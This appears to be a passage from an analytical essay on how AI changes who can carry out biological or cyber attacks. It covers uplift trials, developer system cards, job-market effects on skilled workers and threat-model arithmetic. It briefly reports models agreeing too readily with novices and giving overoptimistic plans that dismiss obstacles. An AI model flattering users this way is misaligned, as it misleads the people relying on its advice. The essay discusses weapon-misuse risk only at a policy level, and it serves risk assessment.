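
AI did not improve scores on one long task, where the average was 58% without AI and 53% with it. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this had already solved the hardest problem, finding the right information. The result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, but it fits the idea that uplift depends on what other help is available.

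Planning trials test something closer to a real project. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes one in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had Claude models without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the average score was 63% with that model and 25% with the internet alone. The Claude users also made fewer mistakes that would have ruined the plan.

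A similar experiment in 2023 had found no statistically significant difference between people with AI and people without it. The models improved a great deal between the two experiments, though the groups in such trials are usually small. The participants also only had to write a plan. They did not have to obtain materials, carry out the work or keep going when the plan failed.

### Novices in a laboratory

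In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in which eight people attempted fairly basic procedures. Those with Claude did no better than those with the internet alone, but everyone did surprisingly well. If beginners can do basic laboratory work from online instructions, tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many specialists have assumed, and there is less missing skill for AI to supply.

A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports on 153 people whom the research organisation Active Site brought into a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. They worked without instructions or teachers for four hours a day on five tasks that modelled parts of a difficult virology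 project. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with no safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. In the easiest of the three, keeping cells alive, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

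Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, even though it did not help more of them finish. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (which would mean AI made success less likely) to 2.62.

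The trial does not rule out a useful effect on completing the core tasks. So few people finished them that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a difference even if AI had doubled the odds. The likely upper limit on the uplift was estimated at 2.62-fold, which makes a tenfold or hundredfold uplift from these models improbable, at least for separate tasks in a well-equipped laboratory.

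The participants' experiences help explain the weak result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a healthy cell looks like or how to hold an instrument. AI gave good step-by-step guidance for the cell task but often gave wrong answers on a task that required choosing the right DNA fragments and chemicals. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Those who used AI most did not do better either.

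AI did not make people more persistent. Sixty-four people in each group met the attendance requirement (83% of those with AI and 84% of those without it), and both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration. The volunteers received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, but about one in six dropped out or missed too many sessions. Someone working alone and in secret would have to fund the work and motivate themselves.

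The trial was also easier than a real project in other ways. The laboratory was already equipped, the researchers had simplified some of the work, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into a finished product. But participants had only four hours a day and could not study at home, whereas a determined person could take longer.

The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. A comparison of the two large trials supports this, although they used different tasks and participants. Both trials mainly used models from the first half of 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Reflection has begun laboratory trials with more capable models, but no one has published results from a trial on the scale of Active Site's that used models from late 2026.

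### What developers report about novices and experts

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and the risks they found. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic assumes that the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic says it assumes this out of caution, because it is hard to be sure. It also judges that the model cannot replace the few specialists a well-funded group would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

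Other developers have also become less confident that their models can't help novices. According to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. But when Google and Anthropic asked people to test Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally helped experts work faster and tended to confuse novices, partly by agreeing too readily with their ideas and leaving out details.

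Anthropic found a similar difference between users of Mythos 5.1. The model gave optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until challenged. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who didn't know how to question its advice caught fewer of these errors and carried the rest forward. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. The fellows said they had needed their own expertise to ask useful questions.

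Experts also gained from the model, though less than one might expect from its test scores. Biologists gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. Nobody has yet rated an Anthropic model as equal to a world-leading expert.

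A 16-hour exercise tested people between these two groups. Five PhD biologists worked with experts in using AI to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included a plant disease specialist, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the others'. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

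The exercise had only five teams and ended with a written plan, so it cannot settle much. It still suggests that AI can help a trained scientist move fairly easily into a neighbouring specialism, a kind of help that Aum Shinrikyo's biologist lacked.

Anthropic thought Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop such weapons, and was uncertain how much it might speed up people with expertise. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities they would not find elsewhere.

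These are judgements by a company about its own products, and they rest on small panels. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, recommends that Anthropic run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. It also notes that Anthropic now concentrates on whether its models can replace or speed up experts, because the company already assumes that several of its models can help people with basic training. This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but it leaves the size of the uplift for novices least certain for the most capable models.

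### Who gains most

AI now helps both novices and experts, but it supplies knowledge much more readily than the other parts of a skill. It can help with troubleshooting when the user describes the problem well and can recognise a bad answer. In the 2025 trials, it added little to manual practice and had no measurable effect on patience. Forum members found that it did not bring them customers.

People with some relevant training therefore probably gain the most in practice. A programmer can test the code that AI writes, and a microbiologist can spot an absurd quantity. They also have the judgement to use knowledge from outside their own field. A complete novice may get the same answer but be unable to tell whether it is right.

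The filter would still work for trained scientists, since a microbiologist has a career to lose with or without AI, but it would have to work on many more people. Sharkey estimated that there were roughly 100,000 academic life scientists and that 6,000 to 10,000 of them had the relevant ability. If AI gave all of them that ability, the number of capable people would be ten to seventeen times as large, without counting anyone outside the profession.

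The filter is less likely to stop people with only an undergraduate science degree. Millions of people fit this description, and many work in ordinary jobs or have none. They have less to lose than a virologist and have had less of the training that might have screened them out or restrained them. If Anthropic's cautious assumption about its models is correct, AI without safeguards could give some of them the skill to cause harm without the career that usually comes with it.

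AI help for established experts affects the filter differently. If AI raises an expert's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.75, their bar in the choice rule falls from 2,000 to about 1,333, even if their pay and stake stay the same. AI can make an attack more tempting to people who still have good careers. It also makes experts more dangerous if the filter fails to restrain them.

At low levels of uplift, help for skilled people can matter more than help for novices. In the example of a million people, multiplying the unskilled group's chance of success by 1.4, as Active Site estimated for a typical laboratory task, would add about 0.04 expected successes. Raising each of the two skilled people's chance from 50% to 60% would add 0.2. The 1.4 is for a laboratory task rather than an attack, and the other figures are invented, but the example shows why the experts whom Transformer interviewed could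 reasonably worry more about a disgruntled virologist than about a novice. The filter remains valuable as long as most of the danger comes from skilled people.

AI may also change an offender's chance of being caught. A person who asks a chatbot for help does not have to ask a colleague or another criminal, who might refuse or go to the police. But this secrecy is far from guaranteed, because companies can monitor how people use their models. Hughes and colleagues point out that chatbots also give law enforcement a new place to watch for offenders.

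 (Mallory is the name cryptographers conventionally give to a malicious attacker.)

Patience may be the next part of the skill that AI supplies, at least for work done on a computer. A chatbot's user has to try each suggestion and come back when it fails, but an agent that works towards a goal by itself can continue through hundreds of failures while the user does something else. If long and tedious work has kept impulsive people out of serious cybercrime, such agents would remove that obstacle as well as the need for knowledge. In biology, someone still has to spend weeks in the lab, and most of the novices who did so in 2025 failed even with AI help.

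## Could AI reduce what skilled people have to lose?

AI can weaken the filter without teaching anyone anything, by lowering what programmers or virologists can expect to earn. People who already have dangerous skills would then give up less by offending. In the choice rule, T and K fall while q stays the same. Safeguards on chatbots do little about this, because these people don't need a chatbot's help to do harm.

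### Skilled work in late 2026

The United States has an estimated 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a new nonprofit with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall is mostly due to employers hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off.

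Young people have fared worst, according to payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at American firms and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and the gap among young workers appeared in hiring rather than base pay.

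Programmers follow the same pattern. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found almost 20% fewer software developers aged 22 to 25 than in late 2022, but 6 to 12% more older developers at the same firms. The index may not be independent confirmation, since it also used payroll data on millions of workers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that American software job listings rose 15% overall, led by senior and AI-related roles.

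Figures on job advertisements for security staff conflict. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that advertisements across the G7 countries grew by 65% for senior security roles and by only 5.9% for junior ones. But CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 26.4% fewer American security advertisements in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. That year was unusually busy, and the 2026 total is only about 4% below that of 2024. Advertisements for penetration testers, whose skills are among those gangs pay most for, fell by 26.6% between the second and third quarters. Employers can stop advertising without dismissing anyone, so these figures are weak evidence of how many security staff are out of work.

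### How far AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap they found. The evidence for that explanation is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, is largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them, and remains when the economists leave out technology firms. But the gap shrinks when they allow for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) also points out that hiring for exposed entry-level jobs had begun to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. The Burning Glass researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of their 1.5 million.

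Evidence of an effect is weaker in other countries. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) reports that private-sector employment in Norway grew by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed between October 2022 and February 2026. A Danish study reviewed in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) found that AI adoption was not the main reason employment fell among young workers there.

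Even in the United States, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in new graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result. This is compatible with the payroll figures if graduates who once would have become programmers are now doing something else. A graduate who works in a shop is not unemployed, but has less to lose than one with a career in software.

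The evidence on pay is also divided. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations that use AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. This is almost the reverse of the payroll study's findings. But the wage losses were largest among low earners, with no significant effect on top earners, and the payroll study found no gap for experienced workers, so neither study shows that established experts have lost much so far.

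### Young scientists with worse prospects

Skilled people can also come to have less to lose for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2025, as the US government was cutting research funding and tightening policy on foreign students, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine for *Before the Exodus?* (2026). They asked respondents how likely they were to stay in academia and in the US, and how they would have answered six months earlier.

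The share who expected to stay in academia fell from 66% to 44%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S*, though the paper's abstract gives the later figure as "barely half". The share who expected to stay in the United States fell from 93% to 72%. Fewer were content with having started a PhD. About a quarter of the respondents had answered the question about their PhD before the change of government, and their earlier answers matched what they now recalled, which suggests they weren't remembering the past as better than it was.

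Only about 7% of the more than 13,000 people the researchers wrote to replied, and the most worried may have been the keenest to answer. The survey also measured plans, which people may not carry out. A fifth of the Russian scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey would consider working for a rogue state, yet very few are known to have done so. The young Americans in this survey said nothing about misusing their skills. Many who leave academia will presumably find work in industry, often for better pay. They expect to lose a particular career, a much smaller loss than Soviet weapons scientists suffered in the 1990s.

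Still, these people have advanced biological training and are at the age when they would normally be acquiring something to lose. If AI began to take over laboratory research while public funding was falling, both changes would reduce their prospects.

### Effects on the other side

AI could also lower what crime pays programmers, because a gang that can get its code from AI needs fewer of them. In Lochner's model, skill continues to deter crime if its value in crime falls at least as fast as its value in lawful work. The job advertisements Kaspersky collected show little sign of a fall up to mid-2025, since gangs still offered developers about the same pay as in 2020–22. But inflation had made that pay worth less, and the data end before the strongest coding models appeared.

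Unlike a gang's employees, people who run their own schemes gain when AI replaces paid staff, because they keep the ransom. If they can do without a payroll like Conti's, they can profit from much smaller ransoms. AI may therefore make running a scheme more attractive, even as it makes working for a gang less so.

AI safeguards could make crime more tempting for skilled programmers. If AI writes ordinary software but refuses to write ransomware, it competes with programmers for lawful work, while gangs still need people for the work it refuses. Lawful pay would then fall faster than criminal pay. This is not a good reason to remove safeguards, which also keep novices from gaining the ability to attack.

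Skilled people who use AI well may have more to lose than before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research on freelancers in which demand for writing and translation dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found faster job growth for experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge. These are the workers whom opportunity cost is supposed to deter from misuse, and it may now deter them more strongly.

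AI may also raise c, the chance of capture, by searching records too large for investigators to read, though offenders can use it to hide evidence. Nobody can yet say which effect will matter more. The table applies some of these changes to the earlier example of the expert with a career, again using invented figures.

| Change | q | T | c | K | V needed to attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 100 | 0.5 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
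| Pay and stake halve | 0.50 | 50 | 0.5 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Pay and stake halve, and AI helps with the attack | 0.75 | 50 | 0.5 | 900 | 667 |
| Pay and stake halve, and capture becomes certain | 0.50 | 50 | 1.0 | 900 | 1,900 |
| Pay and stake rise by half, and AI helps with the attack | 0.75 | 150 | 0.5 | 2,700 | 2,000 |

Better detection is a weak substitute for a good career as a deterrent, since even certain capture does not quite make up for halving what the expert has to lose. Detection also deters people with poor prospects less, because raising c by 0.1 adds 180 to the expected cost for someone with a stake of 1,800 but only 90 for someone with a stake of 900. In the last row, AI makes the expert 50% richer and 50% more likely to succeed, and the two effects cancel out.

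Lower criminal pay is not in the table because it reduces V, the value of success, and does not change the bar. It protects only against crimes that people commit for money. If AI lowered both lawful and criminal pay, mass violence might therefore become more tempting while ransomware did not.

### Trained people without a career

Most people who lose a skilled job keep their experience, professional contacts and often some savings, none of which a graduate who never gets a first job has. In Brazil, prosecutions after a layoff rose far more among young or recently hired workers, so a shortage of entry-level jobs may matter more for crime than layoffs of senior staff. The comparison is imperfect because people who were never hired have not lost a wage they relied on.

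What a graduate has to lose is mostly a career they expect to have. An 80% chance of a career worth 1,800 is worth 1,440 to them, and halving that chance reduces its value to 720 before they have earned anything. Soviet weapons specialists at first expected their crisis to pass, but a young programmer who expects AI to keep improving has less reason to wait for things to get better.

These graduates are also probably among the people who gain most from AI help, since they know enough to test its answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the written knowledge people learn in formal education more easily than the know-how they gain at work. That would explain why employers want fewer beginners. It also means that AI can make graduates more capable while making it harder for them to start the careers that should have come with that ability.

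The danger is greater in computing than in biology, because an unemployed programmer still has a computer, while an unemployed biologist has no access to a laboratory. Fewer entry-level jobs also mean that fewer people learn practical laboratory work, so the number of fully trained biologists could eventually fall.

The likely effect on ordinary crime is modest. If one in five would-be programmers missed out on a career and became 23% more likely to offend, as dismissed workers did in Brazil, offending by the whole group would rise by less than 5%. If the increase were instead 60%, as it was for property crime after layoffs in Norway, the group's offending would rise by 12%. Even so, 12% more offenders could do a lot of damage in cybercrime, where one capable person can attack hundreds of organisations. The layoff studies give no usable figure for mass harm.

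### Have displaced workers turned to crime?

The evidence that AI has already pushed skilled workers into crime is thin. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dark Web Becomes a Safety Net for Displaced Tech Talent* argues that companies are automating junior roles and that the people who would have filled them are looking for work on criminal forums. It relies on Kaspersky's study of forum posts. A Kaspersky analyst says the criminal job market is "absorbing the unemployed, the underage, and the overqualified".

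That is a security company's interpretation of job advertisements. The figures do not show how many applicants had lost a job or failed to find one, whether AI contributed, or how many later committed a crime. Some applicants were teenagers who had no career to lose. The article does not describe anyone who lost work to AI and then committed a crime.

The three American ransomware attackers who worked in the security industry do not support the theory either, since they had good jobs when they began. A proper test would link employment records to criminal charges, as the Norwegian and Brazilian studies did, and compare people who qualified in fields exposed to AI just before hiring slowed with those who qualified just after. This would still miss offenders the police never identify, who are probably the majority in cybercrime.

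AI might also make it harder for existing offenders to leave crime. When police seized the websites of booter services in 2022, at least one operator who gave up looked for freelance programming work. If AI takes over much of that work, people in the same position will have less reason to stop.

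## How should a threat model count people with both skill and motive?

AI can give dangerous abilities to people who used to lack them, and it may leave some skilled people with less to lose. To combine the two effects, a threat model can divide the population into groups by skill, estimate the expected harm from each group and add up the results. For each group,

expected harm = N × p × f × q × H

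N (the number of able people) and p (the share of them with the motive) are the same as in Bostrom's argument. Of the people with both skill and motive, f is the share who follow through to a completed attempt. The chance that a completed attempt succeeds is q, and H is the harm a success would do. All five have to refer to the same act over the same period. Someone who gives up halfway already lowers f, so an analyst who also lowers q by counting that person as a failed attempt would underestimate the danger.

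### One rate for everyone

Suppose that 20,000 people could carry out a certain attack, and that one in 10 million people like them has the motive. The expected number of motivated people is then 0.002, so there is about a one in 500 chance that even one exists. A new tool then gives another 20 million people the ability. An analyst who applies the experts' rate to these newcomers would expect 2 of them to have the motive. But that estimate is too low if the experts' rate was low because they had careers to lose, since most newcomers don't have such careers. If one newcomer in a million has the motive, the expected number is 20.

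| Group | People | Share with the motive | Expected number with the motive | Expected number if 1 in 100 follows through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| Newcomers, if they resemble experts | 20 million | 1 in 10 million | 2 | 0.02 |
| Newcomers, if they are ten times as likely to have the motive | 20 million | 1 in 1 million | 20 | 0.2 |

With these figures, all of which are invented, using the experts' rate for everyone makes the newcomers look ten times less dangerous than they are. Using the newcomers' rate for everyone makes the experts look ten times more dangerous than they are, which understates the tool's effect. The number of people with both skill and motive grows about ten thousandfold with separate rates, but only about a thousandfold with either single rate, in line with the number of capable people.

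If only 1 in 100 people follow through, every figure is divided by 100, which leaves the comparison between groups unchanged but makes a big difference to the conclusion. When the expected number of people who attempt an attack falls from 20 to 0.2, the chance of at least one attempt falls from almost certain to about 18%.

The factors also affect one another. Under the choice rule, a better chance of success makes an attempt more tempting, so a tool that raises q can also raise p. A threat model that changes only q would leave out the people who decide to make an attempt because the tool improves their chances.

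### Would they follow through?

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that AI could be useful to violent people without many of them using it, an objection he has rarely seen anyone raise. A biological attack might well infect the attacker, would be hard to aim at particular people, and does not match the military fantasies that attract many violent people. Even with an AI guiding every step, an attack could take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

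These reasons affect different parts of the formula. If biological weapons do not appeal to most violent people, p is lower for a biological attack than for violence in general, and an analyst who estimated p by counting mass shooters would get too high a figure. Impatience lowers f instead, so a tool that takes over the tedious work could raise f without making the weapon any more appealing.

Amodei replies that he would bet against attacks starting as soon as many people have the ability, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack over a few years if millions of people have it. He also thinks advances in biology may make more selective attacks possible, which would give some people a motive they don't have now.

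If 20 skilled people a year acquired the motive and one in 1,000 followed through, the chance of a completed attempt would be about 2% in any one year and 18% over ten years. If only one in a million followed through, we would expect one completed attempt every 50,000 years. A low follow-through rate may therefore not be enough for safety, but nobody has measured the rate for mass harm, so we don't know whether it is too high.

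Criminals often ignore methods that researchers expect them to use. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give the example of adversarial images, which contain small changes that make an AI system misidentify what they show. An early paper on the subject had more than 18,000 citations, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case in which criminals had used its main mathematical technique to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera used simple methods, such as wearing a mask.

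Lukošiūtė and Swanda also give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. ChatGPT could write such emails from late 2022, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing complaints in 2023. A monitoring group saw attacks fall sharply after a provider of free internet addresses closed down, which suggests that writing the emails was not what limited the criminals. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that tests of a model's ability cannot measure risk unless analysts also consider whether attackers would save money, reach more victims, need less expertise or avoid detection by using the model.

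This evidence dates from early 2025 or before, and AI-led cyberattacks have since happened on a large scale. It also comes mostly from crimes committed for money, where an easier method works just as well. Someone who could achieve their aim only with a difficult weapon would have more reason to persist.

Groups probably also differ in how often they follow through. If long training selects for patience, experts may be less likely than others to have the motive but more likely to finish what they start. The next table divides the 20 million newcomers into people with some relevant training but no career and people with neither, again using invented figures.

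| Group | People | Share with the motive | Share who follow through | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with careers | 20,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10% | 50% | 0.0001 |
| Trained people without careers | 2 million | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 20% | 0.004 |
| People with neither | 18 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 5% | 0.0009 |

Trained people without careers account for 80% of the expected successes, although they are only a tenth of the newcomers. A threat model that compared only experts with novices would leave them out. Each expert is on average a hundred times as dangerous as someone with neither training nor a career, despite being a tenth as likely to have the motive. If AI agents took over the tedious work and raised the follow-through rate of people with neither to 1%, that group would become the most dangerous of the three.

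### How many attackers does a disaster need?

Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that many cities would have been destroyed, because a large population would contain hundreds of people willing to destroy one. He considers it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000, but the rate is a guess.

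The number of attackers needed for a catastrophe depends on how much harm each can do. Hundreds of people would have to use the imaginary bomb to devastate civilisation. But Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years if a single release of a biological weapon could kill billions, even if five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make it.

He expects little benefit from making the motive rarer. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, and he treats the ranges one to ten, ten to a hundred and a hundred to a thousand as roughly equally likely. If 8,000 people had the motive, halving their number would prevent disaster only if the technology required between 4,000 and 8,000 of them. He estimates that halving it would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10%.

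In the formula, by contrast, halving p halves the expected harm. They differ because the formula adds up the harm from separate attacks, which suits ransomware, while Bostrom is concerned with a disaster that could happen only once. If we expected 20 successful attacks and one was enough to cause the disaster, halving that to 10 would leave disaster almost certain. If we expected 0.2, halving it would cut the chance of disaster from about 18% to under 10%. Giving scientists secure careers could therefore prevent much harm while few people have the ability, but it would make little difference once millions do.

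Bostrom similarly argues that if a dangerous technology at first worked only in certain laboratories, closer checks on job applicants there could noticeably reduce the risk for a few years. He thinks that once an average person could use it, governments would need to be able to detect and stop almost anyone who began preparing an attack. He acknowledges that such surveillance could have serious downsides but does not try to weigh them.

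The case for restricting access depends on how many people have the motive but lack the skill. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to the limits of technology and holds that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. It therefore favours measures against poorly resourced attackers, such as screening DNA orders and improving AI safeguards. If Olvera is right that biological weapons suit few people's aims, those measures would stop fewer attacks.

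### A few strong attackers or many weak ones

Even if weak attackers are far more numerous, strong ones may be more likely to succeed. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models an attack as a chain of steps from intention to biological event. An attacker has to pass every step, and more powerful attackers have a better chance at each. The model assumes that attackers' power follows a power law, with a great many weak attackers and very few strong ones.

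As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 weak attackers each have a 50% chance of passing any step, and one strong attacker has a 95% chance. If the attack has 15 steps, we would expect 0.03 successes from the weak attackers combined and 0.46 from the strong one. With 5 steps, we would expect 31 and 0.77. Sandberg and Nelson similarly conclude that the likely perpetrator is powerful when there are many steps, but that a weaker attacker can quickly become the more likely perpetrator as the number of steps falls.

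The chain starts with the attacker's intention, so a threat model has to apply the filter before the first step. In the simplified example, the weak attackers become the greater danger once there are 10 steps or fewer. If the strong attacker were only a tenth as likely to have the motive, that threshold would rise to 14 steps, and a tool would have to remove less of the difficulty before most of the danger came from people with little skill.

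Sandberg and Nelson find that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit on success. Suppose a novice has a 90% chance at each of nine steps and a 0.1% chance at the tenth. Perfect help with the nine easier steps would make success about 2.6 times as likely, while raising the chance at the hardest step to 10% would make it 100 times as likely. A threat model should therefore account for whether AI helps with the step that stops most people, which might require patience or practical skill rather than knowledge.

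A group's average ability can hide its most dangerous members. If 10 of the 1,000 weak attackers had a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, about two of them would be expected to complete a 15-step attack, far more than the other 990 combined.

### How cyber risk models count attackers

Cybercrime is common enough that researchers have tried to estimate some of these factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the financial harm per success. The researchers estimated these factors first without AI and then with it.

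Murray and colleagues infer intent from the type of attacker and the type of attack, rather than treating motive as a separate factor. Their number of attackers includes only people who already have the motive, so it combines N and p from the formula at the start of this section.

Their model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms starts from an assumed 700 existing partners of ransomware gangs. They estimated that about 200 of these were organised groups of around ten people, then kept only the groups that attacked firms of that size, both locked and stole data, and broke in by a particular method. This left about 10 groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

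The calculation starts with criminals, so it does not show how many programmers could have joined them but chose other work. If mass redundancies doubled the share of programmers willing to join a gang, the model would not change until an expert raised the estimated number of groups.

Murray and colleagues did consider motivation when they estimated the number of attempts. They assumed that a group might need about one ransom a month to support itself and keep its members motivated. With a 10% chance that an attack succeeds and a 30% chance that the victim then pays, this would require 400 attempts a year. They gave more weight to how much work ten people could do, and settled on 200.

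Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how AI would change this model, discussed their reasons and estimated again. They disagreed about whether AI would bring in new attackers. Some thought technical skill was not the hardest barrier, because a newcomer has to be accepted as a gang's partner, and one gang had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware that was already public, especially where law enforcement is weak. Critics replied that victims take a threat seriously only if they have heard of the group. Another view was that the number of attackers could rise without newcomers if existing groups switched to this kind of attack.

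A gang that changes its methods was already willing to offend, so only new entrants can show whether a lack of skill had been keeping people with the motive from offending. A forecast that AI will double the number of attackers is therefore hard to interpret unless it separates newcomers from existing criminals who have switched methods.

The experts also disagreed about whether existing groups would want to attack more often if AI saved them time, since more attacks bring more risk of police attention, and they found this hard to include in their estimates. In general, their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of the chance of success, and the gap between experts widened for more capable AI. The part of the model that includes motive is therefore among the least certain.

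For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used an AI model to simulate five experts. In the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts' estimates. Across the nine models, estimated uplift was not consistently higher for either weak or strong attackers. This is weak evidence about real attackers, since most of the figures came from an AI model. The researchers call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

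### Who AI companies have in mind

AI companies mostly use thresholds instead of calculating expected harm. According to Murray and colleagues, a company usually tests whether a model has a dangerous capability and adds safeguards if it does. To set a threshold, the company has to decide whom the model might help, but it doesn't have to estimate how many of those people want to cause harm.

The companies describe that person in different ways. When Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was concerned about the model helping "people with basic STEM backgrounds". Amodei has since described the person as having a STEM degree, but not specifically in biology. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls anyone with a basic relevant technical background a "novice", and has a higher threshold for helping experts create new kinds of threat. Google DeepMind's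 Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 refers to people or groups by their resources, which are low to medium, rather than by their training.

Novices and people with few resources are not always the same people, so tests designed around one group could miss people in the other. For example, an unemployed virologist has few resources but is not a novice, while a rich cult without any biologists may contain only novices. None of the definitions includes what the person has to lose, so a biology graduate with a good job counts as the same kind of user as one with no prospects.

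The thresholds also give no figure for motive. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm, which must depend on how many people would make an attempt, but does not specify that number. Anthropic acknowledges that governments know more than it does about the plans and intentions of possible attackers. It also reports that its staff disagree about how large the biological risk is and whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully.

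A company has good reason not to rely solely on the belief that few users have bad intentions when it decides whether to release a dangerous model. But motive still affects the decision even if the company leaves it out of the calculation. A company that worries about science graduates but not the general public is judging ability, and one that gives professional biologists fewer restrictions is also judging motive.

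### What to measure

Developers need to measure uplift for novices and experts separately, because the two groups differ in number, motive and follow-through. An average across both could stay the same while the danger moved from one group to the other. Trials should also include people with relevant training but no specialist job, since they may gain more from AI than novices do and have less to lose than established experts.

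Some decisions do not require an estimate of how many people have a motive. If a safeguard halves novices' chance of success, it halves the expected harm from novices, whether one in a million of them has a motive or one in a billion. A developer needs to know how motive differs between groups mainly when deciding which group to protect against first.

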